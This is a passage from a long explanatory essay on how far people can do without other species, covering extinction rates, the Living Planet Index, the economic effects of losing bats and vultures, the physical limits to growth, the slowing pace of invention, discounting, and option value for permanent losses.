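A government that cannot count every fish caught may do better to ban efficient equipment than to set a quota. Maryland long required boats dredging for oysters to work under sail, which an inspector could check from the shore. In the example, banning sonar keeps the stock at 60 and the catch at 9.6, but landing that catch takes 100 boats. With sonar and an enforced quota, 50 boats could land as much from the same stock, so the ban wastes half the fleet's work.

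## How far can people do without other species?

Farmed fish can replace wild ones for most buyers, who want cod or salmon only as food. But wild species also eat crop pests, clear away carcasses and pollinate fruit trees, usually without anyone paying for it. People can lose these benefits long before a species dies out.

### Recorded extinctions and species at risk

Kristen Saban and John Wiens, biologists at the University of Arizona, studied 912 plant and animal species that died out in the past 500 years. They found that losses of plants, land vertebrates and arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) peaked about a century ago (Stolte, 2025, *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*). Most of the lost species lived on islands, where settlers' rats, pigs and goats preyed on or competed with them. Most threatened species today live on the mainland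 and are losing their habitat, so Wiens warns against using past extinctions to predict future ones.

The International Union for Conservation of Nature, which keeps the main list of threatened species, has assessed about 163,000 species. If 912 of them died out in 500 years, the rate was about 11 extinctions per million species a year. *Potential plant extinctions with the loss of the Pleistocene mammoth steppe* gives a natural rate of 0.1–1 and cites estimates of 150–260 for the past five centuries. The higher estimates allow for snails and other small animals that probably died out unnoticed.

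In 2023 Ehrlich and the ecologist Gerardo Ceballos argued that genera, or groups of closely related species, were dying out ever faster, and that this was "destroying the conditions that make human life possible". Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, replied that only 102 genera had died out since 1500, or 0.45% of those assessed. Three-quarters had lived only on islands, and losing them probably had little effect on the world's ecosystems. But the IUCN has assessed species from fewer than 3% of insect genera. Extinctions may also have slowed partly because the most vulnerable species had already died out.

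A much larger number may be at risk. In 2019 IPBES, the international body that advises governments on biodiversity, estimated that about a million of the world's roughly 8 million plant and animal species were threatened with extinction. It assumed that about a tenth of insect species and a quarter of other species were at risk, so about half of the million comes from a tentative figure for insects.

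### How the Living Planet Index averages

The Living Planet Index measures changes in the size of vertebrate populations. WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* (2026) gives an average decline of 73% between 1970 and 2022. The index covers nearly 6,000 species (Geo News, *Populations of wild species fell by an average of 73%*, 2026), less than a tenth of known vertebrates. Ritchie (2026), in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations*, explains that this does not mean 73% of animals or species have disappeared. Of the 35,803 populations in the index, 50% declined, 43% increased and 7% were stable.

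For each population, the analysts calculate the yearly change as

λ = log₁₀(next year's number / this year's number)

They average λ across the populations of each species, then across species, animal groups, regions and finally land, fresh water and sea. They multiply the previous year's index by 10 raised to the final average to get the new index. This makes the index a geometric mean, so a doubling in one population cancels a halving in another.

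Suppose five populations have 1,000 animals each. One falls to 10 and the other four grow to 1,100 each. The total falls by 12%, but the geometric mean falls by 57%.

In *Clustered versus catastrophic global vertebrate declines* (2020), Leung, Hargreaves and colleagues found that an average decline of more than 50% across 14,700 vertebrate populations became slight growth when they removed the 354 fastest-declining ones. That test is one-sided, because removing the worst cases raises any average. When they instead removed the same share of the fastest-growing populations, the average decline grew to 71%.

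Their statistical model is better evidence. It classed about 1% of populations as collapsing and 0.4% as growing explosively, and the other 98.6% had almost no trend on average. But within that 98.6%, land birds and freshwater birds and mammals in the Indo-Pacific region were declining strongly.

A single population can also distort the index if few others have data for the same years. Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch (2024), in *Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index*, found that one population of vipers represented all the reptiles and amphibians on land in Europe and northern Asia from 1974 to 1977. The region's index ended 17% below its 1970 level with those four counts and 72% above it without them.

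Counts of zero cause another problem, because zero has no logarithm. The analysts add 1% of a population's average size to every count in a series that contains a zero, so a population that vanishes counts as falling about a hundredfold. When Toszogyova and colleagues removed the zeros, the world index ended at 52% of its 1970 level instead of 33%. But some of those zeros were real local extinctions, which a measure of wildlife loss should not ignore. The researchers suggest analysing these separately.

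The estimated decline also depends on how the data are weighted. McRae, Deinet and Freeman (2017), in *The Diversity-Weighted Living Planet Index*, calculated a decline of 20% up to 2012 without weights and 58% when regions and groups with more species counted for more. The weights correct for the large number of studies in Europe and North America, but they make the result depend on the much sparser data from the tropics.

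The index is therefore a poor guide to how much wildlife the world has lost. The true loss could be larger than a corrected index would show, because farmers and builders have often destroyed habitats before anyone counted the animals there.

### Which services have substitutes?

The table compares some of the things other species do for people with the nearest substitutes.

| Service | Substitute | Main drawback |
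|---|---|---|
| Pollinating crops | Rented honeybees, or workers with brushes | Honeybees pollinate some crops poorly, and brushing takes a lot of labour |
| Eating crop pests | Insecticide | Expense, and possible harm to people and other insects |
| Clearing away carcasses | Incinerators, burial or processing plants | Poor districts may not be able to pay |
| Filtering drinking water | Treatment plants | They do nothing for life in the river |
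| Supplying crops with nitrogen | Synthetic fertiliser | It takes energy to make and pollutes water |
| Recycling rain over large forests | None on that scale | |

A technological substitute can work well and still cost more than protecting the ecosystem it would replace. In the 1990s New York City expected to pay at least $6 billion for a filtration plant for its water from the Catskill Mountains. It instead spent about $1.5 billion on protecting the land around its reservoirs, and the water stayed clean enough to drink unfiltered.

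Wheat, rice and maize do not need insects to pollinate them, so people would not starve without bees. In 2009 Marcelo Aizen and colleagues estimated that losing all animal pollinators would reduce total crop production by only 5–8%. But most of the lost food would be fruit, vegetables and nuts. Matthew Smith and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a shortage of pollinators already causes about 427,000 deaths a year, because people eat less of these foods.

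### Bats, insecticide and infant deaths

White-nose syndrome is a fungal disease that attacks hibernating bats. Scientists first reported it in New York State in 2006, and it has since spread across most of North America. Healio's *Study links declining bat population to more than 1000 infant deaths* (2024) gives an average death rate of 73% for infected bats, and USGS's *White-Nose Syndrome and Bat Health* reports that affected populations of at least three species have shrunk by more than 90%.

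The disease reached different counties in different years, so the economist Eyal Frank could use its spread as a natural experiment. He compared how insecticide use and infant mortality changed in counties after the disease arrived with how they changed elsewhere over the same period:

effect = change in affected counties − change in unaffected counties

In *The economic impacts of ecosystem disruptions*, Frank (2024) found that after the bats died, farmers used 31.1% more insecticide and infant mortality rose by 7.9%, or about 0.54 deaths per 1,000 births. This amounted to 1,334 additional infant deaths between 2006 and 2017. SciTechDaily reports that crop revenue also fell by nearly 29%, so insecticide seems to have been an expensive and incomplete substitute for the bats. Frank estimated the farmers' losses at $26.9 billion and the cost of the infant deaths at $12.4 billion.

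Any other cause of these changes would have to have spread along the same route as the loss of bats, at about the same time. ScienceAlert reports that Frank also checked that changes in crops, economic conditions or other kinds of death could not explain the results.

Marx-Stoelting, Tralau and colleagues, several of whom work on pesticide safety for a German government institute, reject Frank's conclusion in *Bats, bugs, and babies* (2025). They object that he linked the bat disease to insecticide use and, separately, to infant deaths, but never tested whether deaths rose most where farmers sprayed most. His estimates for infant deaths are also compatible with no effect in most individual years, and they became statistically significant only when he combined the years in pairs.

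Another of Frank's results, which they cite, is harder to explain. When he used estimates of how many bats had died, he found that losing 100,000 bats, the median for a county, raised infant mortality by only 0.007 per 1,000, about 1% of his main estimate. The bat surveys covered individual sites and were not meant to represent whole counties. Such errors can hide a real effect, but the gap is very large. Farmers plausibly replaced bats with insecticide, but the number of infant deaths needs to be confirmed with data on people's exposure to insecticide.

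### India's vultures

India had tens of millions of vultures in the early 1990s. Most Indians don't eat beef, so farmers left dead cattle out for the birds, which could strip a carcass within an hour. In 1994 farmers began treating cattle with diclofenac, a painkiller that had become cheap after its patent expired. The drug destroyed the kidneys of vultures that fed on treated animals, and more than 95% of the birds died. Scientists did not identify the cause until about ten years later.

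Frank and the economist Anant Sudarshan compared districts where the habitat suited vultures with districts where it did not. Death rates in the two groups followed similar trends until the drug arrived and then diverged. Between 2000 and 2005, deaths in the vulture districts were on average 4.7% higher than expected from the trend in the other districts. That is about 104,000 extra deaths a year, or roughly half a million in total. Valued at about $665,000 per life, the loss came to $69.4 billion a year.

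*New Research Links Infant Mortality to Crashing Bat Populations* explains that the rotting carcasses polluted water and fed a growing population of feral dogs, which spread rabies. Frank and Sudarshan found more dogs, higher sales of rabies vaccine and dirtier water in the affected areas. Their case is stronger than the one about infant deaths in America because they have evidence for several steps between the loss of the birds and the human deaths. But India's economy was changing fast in those years and its death records were incomplete, so the exact death toll is uncertain.

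Incinerators could have disposed of the carcasses that vultures used to eat. In Chicago Policy Review's *How Economics and Ecology Interact*, Frank says that India did not replace the birds because this was "prohibitively expensive". That may have been true for a village or a farmer, but a national programme costing several billion dollars a year would have been worthwhile if the deaths really cost $69 billion. The vultures had removed carcasses for free, so no existing budget covered the job once they were gone. It was cheaper to replace diclofenac, the cattle drug that was killing them. Meloxicam treats cattle without harming vultures, and India banned diclofenac for animals in 2006.

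### What would a partial collapse cost?

In 2021 economists at the World Bank combined maps of ecosystems with a model of world trade to estimate what would happen if several ecosystem services failed at once. They assumed that wild pollination fell by 90%, many marine fisheries collapsed and much tropical forest turned to savanna. In the model, world output in 2030 was 2.3%, or $2.7 trillion, lower than without the collapse. The loss was 9.7% in sub-Saharan Africa and 6.5% in South Asia, where more people live by farming and fewer can afford substitutes.

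WWF reports that about half of the world's output, roughly $58 trillion in 2023, comes from industries that depend in some way on nature. The World Bank's estimated loss is less than 5% of that. WWF's figure counts everything those industries produce, even if they would lose little or could adapt, while the World Bank's model allows for farmers and buyers adapting to higher prices.

But 2.3% is probably too low for a collapse on this scale. The model covered only pollination, fish and timber, so it left out services such as the vultures' removal of carcasses. It also assumed that people could replace what they lost about as easily as in normal times. Output is also a weak measure of harm when food becomes scarce, because the poorest people spend little but suffer most.

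### How few species could people live with?

EcoResilience Initiative's *Ecological Collapse is not an Existential Risk* argues that people could survive with 5,000 to 100,000 species, about 1% or less of the total. The group, which works to protect biodiversity, assumes that each essential service needs between one and 20 species in each biome, or type of habitat. It estimates that people need 7,480 species if ecologists divide the world into 85 biomes (about 88 species per biome), and 81,500 if they divide it more finely into 500 (about 163 per biome).

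EcoResilience Initiative says its estimate leaves out some services, as well as species that the essential ones depend on, which makes it too low. But the estimate may also count too many species, because one species can do several jobs or live in several biomes, and a salt lake does not need to supply every service. The group also says the estimate is "really low" for keeping services going worldwide, though more than enough for a handful of people to survive, so it doesn't show how many species 8 billion people need.

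Its second argument is that the collapse of one ecosystem seldom spreads to its neighbours. A search for the worst cascades, in which one loss causes others, found six examples. In one, starfish died off, and their prey, sea urchins, multiplied and destroyed kelp forests. In New Zealand, the extinction of the moa, a giant flightless bird, and the arrival of foreign mammals led to the loss of many plants and half the plant-eating birds. Neighbouring ecosystems did not collapse in any of the six cases. Land that volcanoes or the herbicide Agent Orange had stripped bare tended to recover in 40 to 80 years.

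The group also points to the Netherlands, which has kept only about 15% of its original biodiversity by one measure, yet is among Europe's richest countries. But the Dutch import much of their animal feed and timber from places with more nature left. Recovery after a volcanic eruption likewise depends on seeds and animals from undamaged land nearby. These examples show that people can cope with severe local damage, but they don't show what would happen if the same damage occurred everywhere at once.

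### The danger of losing several species at once

In 1981 Paul and Anne Ehrlich compared species to the rivets in an aeroplane's wing. A plane can lose some rivets safely, but nobody knows which missing rivet will bring it down. Experiments with plants suggest a more gradual decline. David Hooper and colleagues combined many of them in 2012 and found that losing 21–40% of the species in a plot reduced plant growth by 5–10%, and that larger losses did more harm.

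Having several species that do the same job is good protection if they die out independently. Suppose ten species provide a service and half of all species disappear at random. The chance of losing all ten is about 0.1%. If 90% disappear, the chance is about 35%.

Species that do the same job often share the same weakness, however. India had three common species of vulture that fed on dead cattle, and diclofenac poisoned all three. White-nose syndrome has affected 12 of the 50 American bat species that eat insects. In such cases, having several species that do the same job may be little safer than relying on one.

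Large ecosystems may also have thresholds. The Amazon makes much of its own rain, because trees return water to the air and the wind carries it further inland. In 2018 Thomas Lovejoy and Carlos Nobre estimated that clearing 20–25% of the forest could turn much of the rest into savanna. People have already cleared about 17%. EcoResilience Initiative includes the drying of the Amazon among its six cascades. Losing that rain would harm farms far beyond the forest.

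The blog Million Year View, summarising the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, notes that about 1% of species have died out so far, compared with at least 75% in past mass extinctions. But the present losses are 10 to 100 times faster, and Ord thinks continued pressure on ecosystems could create serious risks that nobody has foreseen. For example, a cattle painkiller unexpectedly caused an increase in rabies.

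EcoResilience Initiative is probably right that losing species will not by itself wipe out humanity, but human survival is a low standard for deciding how many species people can do without. About half a million more people died in India after the populations of a few vulture species collapsed, though none of those species had died out.

### Can technology bring species back?

Seed banks are the cheapest way to guard against the loss of plants. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault in Arctic Norway stores more than a million samples of crop seeds. When war cut researchers off from their seed bank near Aleppo in Syria, they used duplicates from Svalbard to grow a new collection. But Sarah Wyse and colleagues estimated in 2018 that 36% of critically endangered plant species have seeds that die if dried, so ordinary seed banks cannot store them.

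Captive breeding has saved some animals. By 1982 only 22 California condors remained. Biologists caught the last wild ones in 1987 and bred them in zoos. There are now more than 500, over half of them in the wild. Many still die of lead poisoning after eating animals that hunters have shot. Breeding cannot restore a species if the cause of its decline remains, and it is too slow and expensive for most of the million species that IPBES considers at risk.

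De-extinction means recreating a species that has died out. In 2003 scientists in Spain cloned the bucardo, a wild goat that had died out three years earlier, but the kid lived only a few minutes. In 2025 the American company Colossal Biosciences said it had brought back the dire wolf. The company had made 20 changes to the DNA of grey wolves, but the DNA of the two species differs in millions of places, so the pups were grey wolves with some dire-wolf traits.

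EcoResilience Initiative expects workable de-extinction in about 65 to 120 years. It hopes that many species whose populations are now too small to survive in the long run will last until then, so it expects climate change and habitat loss to eliminate only 100,000 to 200,000 species. It gives little evidence for either figure, and it acknowledges that recreated animals would still need habitat, protection from disease and predators, and time to learn how to live in the wild. Restoring an ecosystem service also takes many animals. India's breeding centres have raised several hundred vultures, far too few to do the work of tens of millions.

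### The value of species in themselves

Some people would object to these extinctions even if every service the species provided had a cheap substitute. Wiens and Saban accept that losing many island species may have had trivial consequences for people, but they think all living things have inherent value and that driving a species to extinction is morally wrong. EcoResilience Initiative calls the variety of life one of the most beautiful things in the universe.

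In 1973, the philosopher Richard Routley tested this intuition by imagining that the last person on earth spends his final days destroying every animal and plant he can. Nobody will ever need them, yet most people feel that he does something wrong. Part of that feeling may be about the animals' suffering, so we can suppose instead that he destroys only the last seeds of a rare orchid. Many people still think this is wrong, but others see no harm if no conscious being is worse off.

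People who share the intuition still have to decide how much a species is worth. If it were wrong to allow any extinction, whatever the cost of preventing it, a government would have to save an obscure beetle before building a hospital. Wiens and Saban say that people should prevent every extinction they would otherwise cause, but they don't say what to do when money is short. A more moderate view is that a species' inherent value is one reason to save it, which people can weigh against other considerations.

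On this view, a substitute doesn't make up for the loss of the species itself. Incinerators can dispose of dead cows, for example, but people would still have lost the vultures that ate them. Recreating the species may not fully make up for the loss either. In 1982 the philosopher Robert Elliot compared restored landscapes to forged paintings, arguing that people value nature partly for its origin. An exact copy of the bucardo would be closer to the original than a forgery is to a painting, since it would carry the same genes, but scientists would have to make it in a laboratory.

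## How to weigh the two cases over centuries

Extinction is permanent, so the optimists' and pessimists' cases have to hold up over centuries as well as over the decades that most of the evidence covers. Over centuries, even 1% or 2% annual growth runs into physical limits.

### How soon growth would meet a physical limit

The world's energy use has typically grown by 2–3% a year over the past century. The physicist Thomas Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth* (2022), uses 2.3% because growth at that rate multiplies energy use by ten every hundred years. By Crawford's figure, the sunlight reaching the earth carries almost ten thousand times as much energy as people use. At Murphy's rate, energy use would overtake that sunlight in about 400 years, after four tenfold increases. It would match the entire output of the Sun in 1,300 years, and that of all the stars in the Milky Way 1,100 years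 later, even though light takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

The general formula is

years to the ceiling = ln(ceiling / present use) / ln(1 + yearly growth)

The date when energy use reaches the limit depends little on how high the limit is and more on the growth rate. If the earth had a hundred times as much usable energy, growth at 2.3% a year would take only 200 years longer to reach the limit. At 1.3%, the rate at which energy demand grew in 2025, reaching the original limit would take about 700 years instead of 400.

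Heat is another limit, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year and the energy came from a source such as nuclear fusion, which adds to the heat from the sun, Murphy calculates that the earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, since most of the sunlight they catch would have warmed the earth anyway, but the supply of sunlight would then limit growth. Waste heat is now about a tenth as large as the energy imbalance behind climate change, so a century of growth at that rate would make the two about equal.

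Murphy uses these calculations to show that the trend must end, not to predict that the oceans will boil. In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes a similar calculation for the whole economy. If output grows by 2% a year for 8,200 years, it will be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Karnofsky concludes that growth will eventually stagnate, speed up until it reaches the limits, or end in collapse.

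### Can value grow when energy use cannot?

Output is the sum of what people pay for things, and a better song or medicine need not take more energy than the one it replaces. Murphy accepts that output can therefore grow without using more energy, but doubts that this can go on indefinitely. If food, energy and materials make up half of the economy when their supply stops growing, and the economy still grows by 2.3% a year, they will make up 5% of it after a century and 0.5% after two. Murphy finds it absurd that essential goods in limited supply could become almost free, since one person could then buy them all and raise the price.

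The economist Noah Smith had already answered an earlier version of this argument in Noahpinion's *Murphy's law or follies of a finite*. He points out that air is finite and essential, yet it is free and nobody has cornered the market. The comparison isn't quite fair, because there is far more air than people can breathe, whereas in Murphy's scenario people already use all the energy they can get.

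The answer depends on whether people keep wanting more energy as they get richer. A family that doubles its income doesn't eat twice as much, which is why food takes a smaller share of spending in rich countries. If energy is like that, its share of spending can shrink for a very long time. If new services always need some extra energy, growth soon stalls. In the earlier formula, if energy has a 5% share and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output can never exceed 20 times its starting level while the energy supply stays fixed. Steady growth of 2.3% would reach that limit in about 130 years.

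Greater efficiency would raise that limit, but not indefinitely. Electric motors already turn 80–90% of their electricity into motion, and LEDs are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum for white light. Murphy prefers a scenario in which activities that use few resources never exceed 75% of the economy. Under that cap, once the physical economy stops growing, output only doubles. But he admits the cap is arbitrary, and with a 99% cap, output would grow fiftyfold.

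Karnofsky, in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, is more generous about how far value can grow without materials. He imagines that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person who enjoys a whole year of such seconds. At 2% annual growth, the economy would exceed even that in about 9,150 years. He sees no good reason to expect a trend only a couple of hundred years old to last another 10,000, though he doesn't call this a proof. That seems right, but we can't infer from it whether growth will continue for the next two hundred years.

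Crawford expects people to draw on the solar system, and one day the galaxy, long before they exhaust the earth. But capturing the Sun's entire output would allow only about 900 more years of growth at 2.3% a year. His better reply is that the limits are too distant to affect decisions today. Noah Smith agrees, and adds that economists use "long-term growth" to mean a trend that outlasts the business cycle, so longer than a decade or two, and not one that must continue for centuries. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky reports the common reaction "Call me in a few thousand years". He tries to look at growth as an observer billions of years old would, as something that has only just begun.

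Crawford is right for anyone managing a mine or a fishery, but some environmental limits are much closer than 400 years. At this year's rate of emissions, the carbon budget for an even chance of staying below 2°C would run out in about 24 years. The arithmetic of growth also weakens a common excuse for leaving damage to later generations, that they will be vastly richer than we are, because this could be true for several centuries but not forever.

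### Can invention keep its pace?

Simon expected a larger population to produce more ideas, and modern growth theory partly supports him. Charles Jones, in *AI and Economic Growth*, explains that long-run growth in living standards depends on how fast the number of people looking for ideas grows. Simon's optimism could therefore prove wrong if each idea takes more people to find, or if fewer people are looking.

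Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split the growth of technology into two factors:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

Computer chips have doubled in density about every two years for decades, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity has therefore fallen by roughly 7% a year. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues calculated that research effort must double every 13 years to keep growth steady. They also found declining research productivity in crop yields, which is worrying because rising yields have so far hidden the damage from soil loss.

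Other researchers dispute this. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists their objections, including that ideas are becoming cheaper to produce and that the measurements are flawed. The result also depends heavily on measuring improvement in percentages. By this measure, a team of plant breeders that raises yields by half a tonne per hectare every decade becomes less productive, because half a tonne is a smaller percentage of each larger harvest. That decline is a problem if demand for food grows by a fixed percentage a year, but adding half a tonne each decade may be enough if the population levels off.

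Even if ideas are getting harder to find, progress slows gradually. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, describes the growth of knowledge with

growth rate of A = α × N^λ / A^β

A is the stock of ideas, N is the number of people, α is a constant, λ measures how much extra people help, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Bloom's team found values of β around 3 when λ is 1. At that β, if the population stays constant and productivity now grows by 1% a year, growth would slow to 0.25% a year after a century, and output per person would be 59% higher than today. With steady growth of 1%, it would be 170% higher.

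Jones's main concern is that the population may shrink. A stable population needs slightly more than two births per woman, and rich countries averaged 1.7 in the United Nations figures he used. If the population falls by 1% a year forever, all future generations together do only as much research as a constant population would do in a hundred years. In Jones's calculations, living standards then level off at 60–90% above today's. He calls this result the "Empty Planet" and stresses that it is not a forecast.

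Fewer people also do less damage. On Jones's assumptions, total output would be about a fifth lower than today after 50 years and almost 80% lower after 200, so pressure on fish, water and land would fall even if technology stopped getting cleaner. This would come too late for many species, and much of the carbon dioxide would still be in the air. Depletion would be worst with a large, steady population that has stopped inventing, because it would keep using up its best ores and phosphate without finding replacements. Crawford also fears stagnation more than depletion.

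Jones noted in 2022 that artificial intelligence could make up for the missing researchers. He has since argued, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), that "weak links" will delay the largest gains. If AI makes nine of a research project's ten equally long steps instantaneous, the project still takes a tenth of the time, and if AI can do only five, it takes half. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on Jones's essay, although Jones also thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era.

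His successors don't all agree about the weak links. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Davidson and colleagues have built a model in which growth can explode despite such bottlenecks, as long as automation advances quickly enough. Such growth would help with problems that need inventions, but the economy would also reach physical limits sooner. If energy use doubled every year, after about 13 years it would exceed the energy in the sunlight reaching the earth.

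More research also doesn't guarantee research on the right problems. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* reports that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers, but the range of topics shrinks by almost 5% as they move towards fields with plenty of data. Insects and tropical soils have less data, so this shift could draw research away from them.

### What a distant loss is worth today

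Suppose that an action today will cost people 1,000 in 200 years, in any unit of money corrected for inflation. Economists convert this to a present value by discounting:

present value = loss × e^(−r × t)

Here t is the number of years and r is the yearly discount rate. The table shows the present value of a single loss of 1,000.

| Years until the loss | Discount rate 1.4% | Discount rate 4% |
|---|---|---|
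| 50 | 497 | 135 |
| 100 | 247 | 18 |
| 200 | 61 | 0.3 |
| 400 | 4 | 0.0001 |

At a discount rate of 4%, anything that happens more than two centuries from now counts for almost nothing. The 1.4% rate comes from Nicholas Stern (not the Stern who studies rebound), who led a review of climate change for the British government in 2006. Nordhaus preferred to base his rates on the returns investors earn in markets, and used about 4% or more.

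Both positions fit a standard formula:

r = δ + θ × g

δ is how much less a loss counts simply because it comes later, and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. θ measures how quickly money loses its value to people as they get richer. If θ is 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. Stern set θ at 1, g at 1.3% and δ at only 0.1%, to allow for the chance that nobody will be alive to suffer the loss. With the same growth, a θ of 2 and a δ of 1.5%, the rate comes to 4.1%.

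A high δ is hard to defend between generations, because a child born in 2226 will mind hunger as much as a child born today. The growth term is more reasonable, but it depends on the optimists being right about future growth. If consumption per person stops growing, Stern's rate falls to 0.1%, and the loss of 1,000 in 200 years counts as 819. If consumption shrinks by 0.5% a year, the same loss counts as more than 2,200, because it falls on people poorer than we are. So nobody can use a discount rate based on steady growth to dismiss a danger that might end growth.

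Uncertainty about the right discount rate also gives more weight to losses in the distant future. If 1.4% and 4% are equally likely, the average present value of the loss is about 31, the same as at a single rate of about 1.7%. At the midpoint, 2.7%, it would be less than 5. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1998 that, for this reason, the further away a loss is, the closer the appropriate rate is to the lowest plausible one.

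Natural assets need one more correction, because Krutilla expected them to become more valuable relative to manufactured goods. If a forest's relative value rises by 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%, the present value of losing it falls by only 2% for each year until the loss. If a forest is worth 1,000 at today's prices and people lose it in 200 years, the loss then counts as 18 today, instead of 0.3 with no rise in value.

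The choice of discount rate matters much less for losses that begin now and never end. A permanent loss of 1,000 a year has a present value of 1,000 divided by the rate, which is about 71,000 at 1.4% and 25,000 at 4%. Many environmental losses are like this, such as the flood protection a town loses when someone drains a marsh.

### Why permanent losses deserve extra weight

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that it can be worth postponing a permanent change even when its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. People may know more later, and a permanent change prevents them from using what they learn.

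Suppose a landowner can drain a marsh and earn 6 from crops now and 6 in a later period. If left undrained, the marsh is worth 5 now. In the later period, there is an equal chance that it is worth 12, because it turns out to protect a town from floods, or that it is worth nothing. This example ignores discounting.

| Choice | Value now | Expected value later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain the marsh now | 6 | 6 | 12 |
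| Keep it for good, whatever people learn | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Keep it now and decide later | 5 | 9 | 14 |

An ordinary comparison of the first two choices favours draining. But if the owner waits, two outcomes are equally likely: the marsh proves to be worth 12, or the owner drains it after all and earns 6. The average is 9, so the freedom to decide later adds 3 to the value of keeping the marsh. Economists call this addition option value (strictly, quasi-option value).

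The advantage of waiting disappears if the damage is easy to undo or if nobody will learn anything in the meantime. An owner who could restore the marsh at no cost would drain it now, earn 6, and expect 9 later, for a total of 15. Delaying a copper mine preserves few options, because most of the copper stays where recyclers can reach it, but clearing a forest full of undescribed species destroys many.

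Acting now can be better than waiting, even after counting option value. If the marsh were worth only 2 today, waiting would be worth 11 and draining 12. Waiting can also do permanent harm, since a family that goes hungry because land stays wild doesn't get those years back.

### Extinction, lasting collapse or a poorer future

Writers on the long-term future ask whether depletion or environmental damage could permanently ruin humanity's prospects. In *The Precipice*, Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential through extinction, permanent collapse, or permanent dystopia. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he puts the chance that environmental damage will cause such a catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000. He gives the same figure for nuclear war and for climate change, but 1 in 30 for engineered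 pandemics and 1 in 10 for AI.

Nobody can check such numbers against experience, and Ord offers them as rough judgements. The reviewer notes that a more sceptical reader could put the total risk at 1 in 1,000 instead of Ord's 1 in 6. Even 1 in 1,000 is not negligible. If the catastrophe were extinction, the expected loss would be about 8 million people now living, before counting anyone not yet born. If the risk stayed the same every century, it would add up to nearly 10% over a hundred centuries.

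Ord also argues for preserving humanity's options while people are still unsure what matters most. The reviewer replies that survival could trap people in a future of lasting misery, so avoiding extinction does not keep every option open. This objection is weak against preserving soils or species, because losing them makes a miserable future more likely.

Human extinction is the least likely result of environmental damage alone. People live in almost every climate and eat almost anything. A rough estimate by EcoResilience Initiative suggests that some people could survive with a small fraction of today's species.

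A lasting collapse is more plausible, and depletion could then matter in a way that prices do not reflect. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that if a war or pandemic destroyed industrial civilisation, survivors might need coal they could dig with simple tools to industrialise again. Today's buyers have no reason to pay for coal that would be useful only after a disaster, so we can't expect the market to save any. Survivors would have advantages that Jevons's contemporaries lacked, including libraries, refined metal in the ruins and the knowledge that electricity works. They could also smelt iron with charcoal, though Jevons's calculation about forests suggests that they could not do so on an industrial scale. Leaving easily reached coal in the ground is therefore a sensible precaution, and it adds little cost because there are already good reasons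 not to burn it.

Effective altruists, who look for problems where extra effort does the most good, have mostly given resource depletion a low priority. They point out that prices largely correct shortages of owned resources, such as oil or wheat, without help from philanthropists. By one rough estimate, a tenth of all human effort already goes into relieving such scarcity. Prices don't correct shortages of open-access resources, such as the atmosphere and the oceans, so by the same reasoning campaigners would do more good by working on those.

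A minority of effective altruists disagree and expect the energy supply to shrink within decades. They argue that oil is getting harder to extract, and that solar panels and batteries depend on mines and lorries that run on oil. A new mine takes 7 to 15 years to open, and past energy transitions took 50 to 70 years. High prices may not bring enough investment, because expensive energy can cause a recession before the new supply is ready.

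So far the evidence is against them. In 2022 they thought oil production might never return to its level of late 2018, but the world used a record amount of oil in 2025, and wind and solar power are growing quickly. Their argument about timing is stronger. The war in the Gulf has already raised oil prices sharply, and a larger or longer loss of supply could do great harm before lorries and factories switched to electricity. But that would make people poorer for a time, and it would take much more to prevent a recovery permanently.

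The most likely serious outcome is a poorer future, whether from a warmer climate, thinner soil or emptier seas, and it may never count as an existential catastrophe. The loss of India's vultures did not threaten civilisation, but about half a million extra deaths followed. Someone who cares only about human survival can reasonably rank most environmental problems well below engineered pandemics, but someone who also cares how well people live cannot.

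### A procedure for a single resource

Four estimates help to decide how much to rely on invention for a particular resource.

1. **Time until serious harm.** Estimate this as a range, and subtract the years people will need to notice the problem and respond.
2. **Time to a substitute or remedy.** Count the years until most users could have it, not until someone demonstrates it in a laboratory.
3. **Reversibility.** Ask how long recovery would take if the remedy came too late.
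4. **Who pays.** Find out whether the people causing the loss also bear it.

The table applies the procedure to five cases, using figures from earlier sections where they exist.

| Resource | Time until serious harm | Time to a substitute or remedy | Can people undo the harm? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | No clear date; costs rise gradually | Aluminium and scrap are available now | Largely, by recycling | Buyers, through the price |
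| Phosphate | About 140–300 years for known reserves | No substitute, but better recycling within decades | Partly | Farmers, especially poor ones |
| Soil on a slope that loses 5 mm a year | About 60 years | Cover crops and terraces are available now | Not within a lifetime | The owner, later farmers and people downstream |
| A fish stock under open access | Years to decades | A quota is possible now | Often, but northern cod took more than 30 years | Every crew, including future ones |
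| The atmosphere | Harm has begun | Now for much electricity; decades for long flights | Not for centuries | Mostly people in other countries and later generations |

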